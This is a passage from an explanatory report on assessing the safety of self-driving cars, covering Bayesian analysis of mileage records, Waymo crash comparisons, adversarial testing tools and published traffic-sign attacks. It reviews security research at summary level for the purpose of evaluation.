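| Possible car | Prior probability | Chance of no death in 69 million miles | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred times safer than humans | 0.9 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| Slightly deadlier than humans | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

The posterior confidence in the claim is 0.893/(0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. Every other prior that fits the assessor's beliefs gives at least that much.

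The test is a quarter as long as RAND's 275 million miles only because the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the company has met its goal. With 10% confidence, the required distance is 476 million miles. An assessor who judges by the road record therefore still needs proofs and simulations to justify a short test. If the claim is supposed to cover adversaries, the assessor must also take them into account when setting the 90%.

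The method is also strict in that the assessor can't claim the car is better than the company's goal, however many clean miles it drives, because nothing in their prior supports that. With the same beliefs, one death raises the required distance from 69 million to about 1.56 billion miles. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a car that meets the goal would almost never kill anyone, perhaps once in 10¹⁵ miles, so the death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

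Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst prior for a different question. The worst prior for the claim "the death rate is below the human rate" isn't the worst one for estimating the average death rate. An assessor who uses it for that estimate will err on the optimistic side while believing that they are being careful.

### Letting each safe period justify a larger one

Even 69 million miles is a lot of driving for a vehicle that is not yet trusted, so Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) proposed a staged approach, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. The company starts with a small deployment, and conservative Bayesian inference gives a lower limit on the probability that the next stage will also be free of failures. As safe miles accumulate, the assessor can justify longer stages.

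Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that could kill anyone, and has no idea how often a faulty car would do so. The car then completes a million miles without a death. If it has a fault that kills often, the fault would probably have shown itself already. If the fault kills very rarely, it probably won't do so in the next million miles either. The worst case is in between, where a faulty car has about a 49% chance of getting through each million miles. The probability of another million miles without a death is then:

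(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49²) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.49) ≈ 0.974

This result doesn't depend on the length of the first stage. A company that accepts a 2.6% chance of a death in the next stage can double its total distance each time, to two million miles, then four, then eight. A more cautious company could increase its total by only half each time, which reduces the chance to about 1.6%.

The first stage has no record on the road, so the assessor can promise only 90%. The company has to limit the danger in another way, such as by putting a supervising driver in each car.

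### When the log doesn't say what kind of error occurred

Crashes are rare, but a car's software makes decisions all the time, and assessors can learn from those too. Salako and Muhammad study the checker described earlier. Interrupting a safe manoeuvre counts as a false alarm, and allowing an unsafe one counts as a miss.

An assessor has to decide afterwards which decisions were right. If the checker allowed the manoeuvre, the assessor can usually tell from later sensor data whether it was safe. If the checker intervened, the assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the car needed to brake.

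To illustrate the result, Salako and Muhammad invent a log of 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of driving conditions. It contains two false alarms, two misses and 49,996 correct decisions. A less detailed log would report only the total of four errors. Salako and Muhammad show that working from this total can make the checker look much more reliable than the detailed log would, even if the assessor uses a conservative method to calculate the overall error rate.

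A simplified comparison shows why. Suppose a good checker makes one error in 10,000 decisions and a bad one makes one in 1,000, half of them misses. A good checker's errors are nearly all false alarms, and it misses only once in a billion decisions. The log contains one error, which was in fact a miss:

| What the assessor knows | How strongly the error favours "bad" over "good" | Further correct decisions needed to cancel it out |
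|---|---|---|
| There was one error | 10 to 1 | 2,600 |
| The error was a miss | 500,000 to 1 | 14,600 |
| The error was a miss, and a good checker never misses | Conclusive | No number is enough |

Good checkers also make errors, but hardly ever of this kind, so an assessor who knows only the total number of errors would miss the reason for alarm.

Salako and Muhammad find the same pattern with conservative Bayesian inference and much stricter targets. When the log contains no errors, it makes no difference whether the assessor counts the two kinds of error separately. After a single error, it can make a very large difference. In one case, the checker makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who pools the errors needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who counts them separately needs about 10 trillion, provided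 they can show that neither kind of error can be rarer than some tiny limit. If they can't show this, no number of correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

The guarantee that no prior could give a worse answer applies only to the evidence the assessor actually used. If they leave out what kind each error was, someone who includes it may reach a worse answer from the same beliefs. When the log doesn't record the kinds, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the result for every possible combination and reporting the lowest. For four errors there are five combinations, from no misses to four misses.

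Salako and Muhammad don't convert their error rates into crashes per mile, and they assume that the assessor has labelled every decision correctly.

### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo has the largest record, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse (about three, compared with 58 expected at the human rate) and 82% fewer with any injury (about 183, compared with 1,024).

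The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles but doesn't satisfy RAND's test, which requires an unchanging vehicle and no deaths. Waymo has changed its software over the years, and its category "serious injury or worse" combines deaths with serious injuries.

Waymo has also published a study of its first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to Waymo's summary, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* that such studies still come from Waymo, which makes independent ones more valuable.

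The main independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In their July 2026 preprint, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years. They left out motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate.

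Until June 2025, companies had to report even slight contact to the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the crash descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They also counted the doubtful cases, which makes the result less favourable to Waymo. That left 64 crashes:

| Urban area | Driverless Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
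|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Across all four cities, chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's crash rate is 25% to 40% of the human rate.

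Critics have focused on the comparison with human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real*, objects that crash data on self-driving vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The researchers call their judgement about police reports subjective. They also found no occupants in almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed, so fewer people were at risk of injury. 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human crashes. Jacobs adds that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted, so the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with an attentive driver.

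The human crash rate used for comparison depends heavily on the area chosen. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of about 1.3 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Waymo's own injury rate is well below both figures, so its cars do seem to crash less than human drivers, though the size of the advantage is much less certain.

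Insurers want more data before they use the road record to set prices. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an American association of mutual insurers, is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs.

None of this applies to other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Engadget reports that during their introduction in Austin, Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers.

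Crash counts also leave out injuries that happen without a crash. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation that found Waymo and Zoox vehicles had caused dozens of injuries to test drivers in a year, including sprains and whiplash from sudden stops.

### New software and new streets

A road record applies to the software that produced it, in the places where it drove. Waymo drove about four fifths of its driverless miles after 2024, so the IIHS study provides little evidence about its current software. If every change restarts the mileage count, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued, a company that updates its cars every few weeks will never reach 275 million miles on one version.

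Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise. The assessor states how confident they are that the car will be no more dangerous after the change, and the old miles then count for as much as that confidence allows. Suppose the car in their example has driven 69 million miles without a death and now moves to another city. To claim, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier there than human drivers, it needs the following additional miles without a death:

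| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car | Miles needed in the new city |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply if the car stays where it is and receives new software. A small doubt greatly increases the number of miles required. At 80%, the car needs more miles than it did in the first city, because the assessor's 80% confidence that it is no worse than before is a weaker belief than their earlier 90% confidence that it met the company's goal.

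An assessor probably couldn't justify 99% for a retrained neural network from road data alone. They would also need to test the new version in simulation or prove something about the change. But a more modest claim about a common event needs far fewer miles. A fleet that drives millions of miles a month can soon show whether a new version causes more minor injuries, though not whether it causes more deaths.

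Companies have sometimes pointed instead to a fall in disengagements, the occasions when a human test driver takes over from the software. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) consider this trend a misleading and potentially dangerous measure of safety. As the software improves, test drivers trust it more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should. A company that wants a better figure can also discourage its drivers from taking over. Zhao and colleagues do find the trend useful for planning tests.

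### A record from roads with few attackers

Drivers who exploit a self-driving car's caution are already on the road, so the record contains some evidence about them. If Waymo's cars often braked needlessly, whether provoked or not, other vehicles should hit them from behind more often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than cars driven by humans, although the confidence interval narrowly includes the possibility of no difference. But the crash record doesn't show how long other drivers kept a car waiting at a junction.

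Resistance to attacks is harder to judge from the road record because the number of successful attacks depends on both how often people attack the vehicle and how often they succeed. A low number may mean that the vehicle resists attacks well or that hardly anyone has tried.

Suppose a sticker makes a car drive past a stop sign half the time, and one in ten of those failures injures somebody. If Waymo's cars have encountered one altered sign per 100 million miles, their 271.3 million miles would include about three altered signs, one or two failures and probably no injuries, so the record would look the same as if the weakness didn't exist. If the stickers then become more common and the cars encounter one every 100,000 miles, the failures will cause 0.5 extra injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's present rate is 0.67 per million miles, so the total would rise by three quarters without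 any change to the cars.

More clean miles don't solve this problem. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who doubts that successive decisions are independent. As the clean record grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the software first rises but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors may only mean that conditions stayed easy. A lack of attackers is one such condition, and it can last for years and then end quickly.

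The record could still reveal an attack in progress. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at over 220 million miles in March, so by June the fleet was adding about 17 million a month. In the sticker example, injury crashes would rise from about 11 to about 20 a month. Waymo would probably notice this within a month or two, after the attack had caused eight or nine extra injury crashes a month.

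## The case for testing by trying to defeat the vehicle

Testers can look for weaknesses before attackers exploit them. They try to make the vehicle decide wrongly, then report what worked and how much effort it took. A company that relies on its crash record to reveal attacks learns of a weakness only after someone has exploited it.

Molina-Markham and colleagues at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, argue that the simpler test, which gives every vehicle the same set of attacks and counts how many it resists, cannot measure protection against someone who studies the protection before choosing an attack. If the official test consisted of 100 altered stop signs, a manufacturer could train its cars to recognise exactly those 100 and get full marks. An adversary could still mislead the cars by altering a sign in a different way.

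Fixed tests can give misleading results even when nobody games them. Suppose one protection handles 95 of the 100 signs and another handles 90. If an adversary needs ten attempts to find a new sign that defeats the first, and a thousand to find one that defeats the second, the second is the better choice. The MITRE team therefore wants testers to measure how hard it is to find a disturbance that defeats the protection.

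This approach doesn't require anyone to estimate how often people attack cars. It also gives engineers a specific failure to replay and repair.

### How PARAPET scores an attack

The team built PARAPET, a tool that searches a driving simulator for a disturbance that makes the vehicle violate a safety property. Adaptive stress testing also searches a simulator, but for the most probable failure, whereas PARAPET looks for one that a particular adversary could cause.

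The tester first writes the assumptions as probabilistic trust models, which are programs that make random choices with stated probabilities. Running one produces a possible scene and the sensor readings that would result. Software can also work backwards from readings to the choices that probably produced them.

One model describes the adversary. In MITRE's stop-sign study, this is the threat model described earlier, which defines each disturbance by five numbers: the strength of the pattern on the sign, the sign's height, and its tilt in three directions. The adversary can't change the sign's octagonal shape. Another model describes valid behaviour, including which of the car's decisions would be unsafe if it missed a sign or misjudged its position.

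The protection in this study also uses a model. It compares the output of two sign-recognition programs with each other and with a map of where stop signs should be. If the readings are better explained by an adversary than by ordinary driving, it alerts the driver and switches off automated driving.

A simplified calculation shows how the comparison works. Suppose the two programs normally agree on 95% of looks, but under attack their rate of agreement is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. The protection starts with a 1% probability that an adversary is present. One disagreement raises that probability to about 9%, and three in a row raise it to about 95%.

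PARAPET then scores each disturbance by what it achieves:

| Result of the disturbance | Rating |
|---|---|
| The car misses the sign and the protection raises no alert | Effective |
| The alert comes too late for the car to stop, or to stop safely | Moderately effective |
| The protection raises an alert although the car would have stopped anyway | Mildly effective |

The score also favours disturbances that passers-by are less likely to notice. One simulation isn't enough to judge a disturbance, because something other than the altered sign may cause a failure, and a dangerous sign may not cause one every time. PARAPET therefore estimates the probability that the disturbance makes the car violate the safety property, and counts the disturbance as a success if that probability is above a chosen level.

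Trying every sign would take too long. With only five values for each of the five numbers, there are 3,125 signs, which would take 130 days to simulate at an hour each. PARAPET uses Bayesian optimisation instead. After each run, it updates a statistical estimate of how the untested signs would score, then tries the sign with the greatest expected improvement.

### 150 attempts on a stop sign

The researchers compared the protection with a trivial one that never raises an alert. They first ran 45 simulated drives without an adversary, in varied weather and road conditions, to learn how the two recognition programs normally compare. Another 100 runs provided starting data for the search. The search then took 150 steps and found no disturbance that defeated the protection. Each run took about an hour, so together they took more than ten days.

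The two protections scored differently on signs where only one raised an alert. On some other signs, they scored about the same. A fixed test using only those signs would have shown no difference between a working protection and none at all, which is good support for the team's argument about test sets.

The study is much weaker evidence that the protection is strong. The search covered one kind of altered sign, based on a published attack against one of the two recognition programs. An adversary who designed a pattern against both could make both miss the sign. The car could then detect the attack only from its map, which may not include a temporary sign. The simulated car also had a single camera, so both programs depended on the same images.

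The 150 failed attempts also don't measure how hard the protection is to defeat. For that, the researchers would need to know how much of the range of possible signs the search covered, and they leave coverage measures to later work. If the 150 signs had been independent random draws, the assessor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of possible signs defeat the protection. That limit doesn't hold for a guided search, and it wouldn't rule out the single sign an adversary needs.

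To check the simulator, the team printed three altered signs that had scored low, average and high in simulation, then drove a real car towards them in a car park. The real scores differed from the simulated ones, but the signs ranked in the same order. This is encouraging, although the order of three signs would match by chance one time in six.

### Giving the decision system a false scene

Testers can also insert errors directly into the scene description instead of tampering with signs or sensors. This shows which errors would cause a crash, regardless of how an attacker might produce them. It also simulates an attacker who can falsify data in the vehicle's computers.

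Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, tested two decision systems this way in five simulated traffic situations. They looked for errors that seemed harmless by the usual measures of perception quality but still caused a crash. Their search first deleted each nearby vehicle from the scene description for the whole run to find which ones mattered, then looked for the shortest gap in detection that still led to a collision. Finally, it restored as many of the missing detections as it could, slightly out of place, keeping each change that improved the perception score without preventing the crash.

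These are the errors it arrived at when maximising a standard perception score:

| Situation | Missed detections | Correct detections | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 | 389 | 6 cm |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 | 706 | 10 cm |
| Right turn | 27 | 600 | 2 cm |
| Following a car that overtakes | 67 | 615 | under 1 cm |
| Following a car in lane | 148 | 327 | 6 cm |

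In the left turn, one missed detection and a few centimetres of error were enough. Most of the attacks had better perception scores than a leading detector had in 99% of the scenes where the team measured it. An excellent perception score therefore does not guarantee safe driving.

Random testing had missed all of these failures, which the guided search found directly. The researchers had tuned the vehicle until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each situation, but 100 samples without a collision can't rule out a failure rate of 2%.

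The failures were also isolated. When the researchers added small random changes to the errors, most crashes disappeared. Someone interfering with a camera from the roadside would have trouble producing an exact sequence of errors, but an attacker with access to the vehicle's computers might manage it. Sadeghi and colleagues can't say how probable such errors are in ordinary driving. Each one they found was fairly likely according to their model of the detector, but nobody can add up the probabilities of those they didn't find.

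Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared different kinds of error. Their simulated car had to cross a one-way street while five vehicles with right of way approached. They ran it 8,695 times with only normal sensor error and 9,661 times with the injection of false perception switched on. Without injected errors, it crashed in roughly one run in a hundred. Injection tripled the odds of a crash:

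| Injected error | Odds of a crash, relative to normal runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.2 times |
| A whole region is invisible | 4.9 times |
| Positions are rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| A phantom vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| Perception lags by 0.3 or 0.6 s | 1.8 times |
| Distances are wrong by a constant proportion | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

An engineer can use such a list to decide what to protect first. But the ratios understate the danger of an error that is present. In half of the test conditions, the software randomly selected, once at the start of each run, whether to inject a lasting error. The probability of injection was between 1% and 50%, and on average about four fifths of those runs had no injected error, whereas an attacker would make sure there was one.

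The study also used only one junction and a deliberately simple controller, which picks a gap in the traffic and adjusts the vehicle's speed to meet it. Another decision system might handle missing vehicles well and phantom ones badly.

### Making a cautious car give up

An adversary who only wants to stop the car doesn't have to falsify anything. In the nine faults described earlier, harmless objects stopped a car or made it abandon a manoeuvre. To find these faults, Wan and colleagues first had to define excessive caution, since a car is right to stop for a box in its lane. They wrote rules for when the car should carry on, for instance when every added object is stationary and off the road. If the objects meet a rule's conditions and the car still stops or abandons its manoeuvre, the tester has found a fault.

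The testing tool PlanFuzz starts from a recorded traffic situation, adds objects that obey the rule, and repeatedly moves or changes them. The decision system's output gives little guidance because the car either proceeds or doesn't, so PlanFuzz measures inside the program how close each decision came to changing. If one position of a parked bicycle brings the program closer to a stop decision than another does, the search continues from that position.

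The researchers tested three of the faults in simulations of the whole driving system. In one, objects beside a clear road made the car stop, and it was still stopped half an hour later. In another, a car that only followed the self-driving vehicle kept it from changing lanes, so it failed to follow its route. The researchers also recorded sensor data while a person drove a real car past objects beside a marked lane. When they ran the decision system on the recording, it produced a decision to stop in every frame.

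Only one of the nine faults looks like a programming mistake. The other eight come from safety margins that are too wide or from misjudging what others intend, such as treating a parked bicycle as a cyclist waiting to cross. These are harder to fix, because a narrower margin that gets the car past a harmless box may also bring it too close to a child. The researchers suggest margins that shrink at low speed, but they haven't tested this.

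An assessor who tries to defeat a vehicle therefore has to test for needless stops as well as crashes. Otherwise, a protection like MITRE's could pass by raising an alert at every doubtful sign. In a driverless car, each alert would have to stop the car, so an adversary could stop it whenever he liked.

### From a fooled camera to a wrong decision

The success rates of published attacks usually measure how often a recognition program gives the wrong answer. The vehicle may still behave correctly when this happens, because its tracking software keeps a record of an object for a while after the camera loses it, and its decisions depend on many images.

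Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian in 70% of images, the camera takes 20 images a second, and the tracker drops an object after one second without a detection. If the attack's success in each image is independent of the others, the chance that it hides the pedestrian in all 20 images is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The attack would then hardly affect the car. If its successes tend to occur together, the chance is much higher, so testers have to run the whole system to find out how much the attack affects the car.

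*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports such a test, which ran three published attacks against four object detectors and included tracking, planning and control. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the earlier paper's main result, that attacks can leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged even when they make the detector miss an object more than 70% of the time.

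Recorded data can't fully answer the question either, because the next image in a recording is the same whatever the car decides. On the road, even a small swerve changes what the camera sees afterwards. *AD²* (2026) therefore compares driving systems with and without an attack in a simulation that responds to their decisions.

Such a simulation can also make an attack seem more effective than it is, because a simulated car strays a little from its path even without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests driving models that reason about the scene before acting, subtracts the deviation in a normal run from the deviation under attack. If a car strays 30 cm from its path normally and 50 cm under attack, only the extra 20 cm counts. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the average difference stays above a threshold for a minimum number of consecutive steps.

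### Altered signs and cars on sale

The best evidence about real products comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four 2023 or 2024 car models from leading brands in the United States. These cars recognise signs to assist a driver and are not robotaxis.

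The team reproduced three published attacks that are meant to hide a sign. They designed each attack against two publicly available recognition programs and then tried the result on the cars, whose software they knew nothing about. With stop signs and 25 mph limits, this gave 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times:

| Function tested | Combinations | Hid the sign every time | Never hid the sign |
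|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, Car 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stop signs, Car 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Speed limits, Cars 2, 3 and 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The attacks had an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the papers introducing them had reported against recognition programs they weren't designed for. Yet two of the attacks worked every time on a car from a leading brand, and one of these had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper. A low average across products doesn't make that car safe, since an adversary can choose which model to attack.

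Three runs per combination is a small number. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time has a 6% chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the car several chances to recognise the sign, and that they never got a mixed result. They couldn't do many more runs before the afternoon light changed.

### A memory that favours fake signs

While looking for an explanation, the team discovered that some of the cars store signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

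Signs are harder to hide from a car that stores any sign it recognises, even briefly, because the attack has to work during the entire approach. A fake sign, however, has to be recognised only once.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a corrected measure of success. They divide the approach into stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If the attack works in the successive stretches with probabilities f₁ to fₘ, then:

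hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

faking succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

With two stretches, attacks that have the same average can give very different results:

| Success in the far stretch | Success in the near stretch | Average | Sign stays hidden | Fake sign accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

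The researchers then measured the three hiding attacks again, against the recognition programs the attacks were designed for. The average success rates were 57%, 87% and 48% before the correction, and 7%, 45% and 5% after it. Another attack method can either hide or fake a sign. Against programs it wasn't designed for, its corrected success rates were 12% for hiding and 64% for faking. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports the finding about fakes, reporting a later test in which two commercial systems displayed a sign that wasn't there in 97% of runs.

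However, memory can't fully explain why the cars resisted the hiding attacks. Car 1 showed no such memory and still recognised every altered stop sign, while the one that failed, Car 2, had it.

The correction also multiplies probabilities, so a common cause can make it wrong, as covered signs did for the calculation with three looks. Suppose an attack always works in cloudy weather and never in sunshine, and half the days are cloudy. It succeeds 50% of the time in each stretch. For three stretches, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of hiding the sign throughout, but the true figure is 50% because the weather is the same in all three. The cars' all-or-nothing results suggest that real attacks may behave like this.

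Speed also affects an attack's chance of success. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, so a car took about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 m, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to memorise a sign and an attack hides the sign with probability 0.9 in each one-second stretch, the formula gives a 24% chance of hiding it at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The low success rate on the car park roof may therefore understate the risk on a street.

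The corrected measure has a further problem when a car must brake for the sign by itself. It counts an attack as a failure if the car recognises the sign at any point before passing it, even if it is then too late to stop. At 30 mph, a car with the reaction time and brakes assumed in the earlier examples needs about 21.7 m to stop. The attack with the 7% corrected rate hid the sign in at least 99.9% of images taken between 20 and 30 m away, but in only 10% of those taken between 5 and 10 m away. If the car first recognised the sign at 15 m, the attack would count as a failure, but the car would pass the sign at about 32 km/h (20 mph). (A car whose camera could read the sign from beyond 30 m might still recognise it in time.) MITRE's safety property avoids this mistake because it requires the car to recognise the sign in time to brake.

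### When nobody finds an attack

A successful attack shows that the vehicle can fail. Sceptics object that an unsuccessful search shows nothing, since the next tester may succeed. Wan and colleagues concede that PlanFuzz can't guarantee that a program has no other faults, because the search may get stuck or a fault may appear only on a road layout that isn't among the starting situations.

Defenders of this kind of testing reply that a failed search is informative if the search is known to be good. Wan and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the quality of the search matters. They removed parts of PlanFuzz and ran each version ten times, for up to 24 hours, from situations where the full tool had already found the nine faults:

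| Version of the search | Faults found | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Full PlanFuzz | 9 | 46 s |
| Without the rules for placing objects | 9 | 165 s |
| Without the measure of closeness to a fault | 9 | 208 s |
| General-purpose testing tool | 0 | – |

An assessor with only the general-purpose tool could have run it for ten days on each situation and concluded that the software was sound.

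Assessors can measure how well a search finds weaknesses by planting known ones in the vehicle's software and counting how many it finds. If an assessor initially sees a 50% chance of a serious weakness, and the search finds 95% of the planted weaknesses but no real ones, the estimate should fall to about 5%. If the search finds only 20% of the planted weaknesses and no real ones, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. This calculation is valid only if a real weakness is about as easy to find as the planted ones, and an adversary may be looking for a kind that nobody thought to plant.

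The effort required also has to be large enough to deter an adversary. PARAPET's unsuccessful search took more than ten days of computing, which a determined amateur could manage, and an adversary needs to do the search only once for a whole fleet with the same software. PARAPET's estimate of the number of attempts applies only if the adversary searches in a similar way. Someone with a better method may need far fewer, as the PlanFuzz comparison shows, and methods improve while the cars are still in use.

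Manufacturers can make a failed search for attacks more convincing by giving testers more help than an adversary would have. PlanFuzz works on source code, whereas Wang and colleagues had to test each car without access to its internal workings. If skilled testers with the source code, the recognition models and several months still can't defeat the vehicle, an outsider with less access and time will probably find it hard too. Even then, the assessor can only estimate how much effort an attack requires, not how often the vehicle will fail on the road.

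## Can an attacker's behaviour be given a probability?

To work out how often a vehicle will fail on the road, an assessor needs to know both how often people will attack it and how hard it is to defeat. Risk analysts, mostly those writing about terrorism, have long disagreed about whether anyone can estimate how often attacks will happen. Rios and Rios Insua describe the two camps. Ezell and colleagues defend conventional methods such as event trees, which assign a probability to each step towards a disaster. Cox and Brown object to modelling a terrorist's actions in much the same way as random accidents.

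The case for probabilities is that nobody can set priorities without them. Suppose a manufacturer can afford to protect its cars against either glare or altered stop signs. Glare makes the cars run 100 stop signs a year, while each altered sign would be run 1,000 times before somebody cleaned it. Altered signs are the bigger problem if one appears every year, but not if one appears every 20 years. A manufacturer that refuses to estimate how often they appear still has to choose which protection to buy, and that choice implies an estimate of their frequency.

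Some deliberate acts also have fairly stable frequencies. Insurers can price car theft from past claims because many thieves act separately and their decisions average out. Attacks on self-driving cars might become predictable in the same way. But if one person publishes a pattern that defeats a whole fleet, thousands of people may copy it in the same week.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that attackers differ from natural hazards because they research their options before deciding what to do. Suppose an assessor thinks a sticker has a 10% chance of working on a fleet, and that there is a 5% chance somebody will put one up this year. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance of a successful attack. But if the attacker tests the sticker on a rented car and uses it only if it works, every sticker that goes up works, and the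 chance of a successful attack is 5%.

Acting on an estimate can also make it wrong. A company might consider an attack 80% likely at one junction and 20% likely at another, and so inspect only the first. An attacker who finds out will choose the second. Brown and Cox point out that such an estimate is less accurate than a random guess if the attacker uses it to choose a target.

The choice between the two views affects how a company should spend its money. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the best ways to divide a limited defence budget against chance and against an opponent. Chance favours concentrating the budget on priority sites, and an opponent favours spreading it. For example, one weakness in a car's software could cause 100 failures a day and another 80. Ten months of engineering would remove either one completely, or half of each:

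| Use of the ten months | Average failures a day if either weakness is equally likely to matter | Failures a day if an attacker picks the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| All on the larger weakness | 40 | 80 |
| Half on each | 45 | 50 |

### Rating the effort instead

The car industry's main security standard largely avoids giving attacks a probability. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), known as ISO/SAE 21434, rates risk by an attack's impact and its feasibility, or how easily someone could carry it out. *Attack Feasibility*, a guide by the software vendor itemis, contrasts this with safety work. Attackers choose the path that takes the least effort, so the rating measures how much effort an attack takes, not the probability that it will occur.

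*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the procedure, in which the assessor lists what needs protecting, how someone could harm it, and each path an attacker could take. Each path gets a feasibility rating, from "high" if it needs little effort to "very low" if it needs very high effort. If several paths lead to the same harm, the assessor uses the rating of the easiest one. The assessor then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

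One recommended way to rate a path is to give points for what the attacker needs. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, reproduce the standard's scores. A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An altered stop sign might score as follows before and after somebody publishes a pattern that works:

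| What the attacker needs | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months: 4 | Up to a week: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Confidential: 7 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **22 (low feasibility)** | **1 (high feasibility)** |

The rating rises as soon as an attack becomes easier, even if nobody has used it yet, whereas a frequency based on past attacks would miss the change. But an assessor can't tell from the rating whether to expect one altered sign or a thousand. The rating also leaves out motive, and many easy attacks may never happen because nobody gains from them. EVITA, a project on securing the networks inside cars, listed motives such as insurance fraud, a faster journey and terrorism, but its points, like the standard's, measure only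 what the attacker needs to carry out the attack.

The ratings also depend on the method and the assessor. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the points method with HEAVENS, a similar scheme that omits the time needed. They designed a conversion to make the two agree, and with it the ratings matched in 189 of 256 combinations of scores and differed by one level in the other 67. They consider this close enough for practical use, which is reasonable for deciding what to fix first. They expect larger differences between the three methods the standard recommends, and they expect experts to score the same attack differently.

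One of those methods rates an attack's feasibility only by the attacker's distance from the target, with higher ratings for more remote attacks. An assessor who treats a sticker as a close-range attack would rate it as less feasible than an attack over the internet, even if the sticker takes an afternoon and the internet attack takes a year.

### A sign the fleet passes 2,000 times a day

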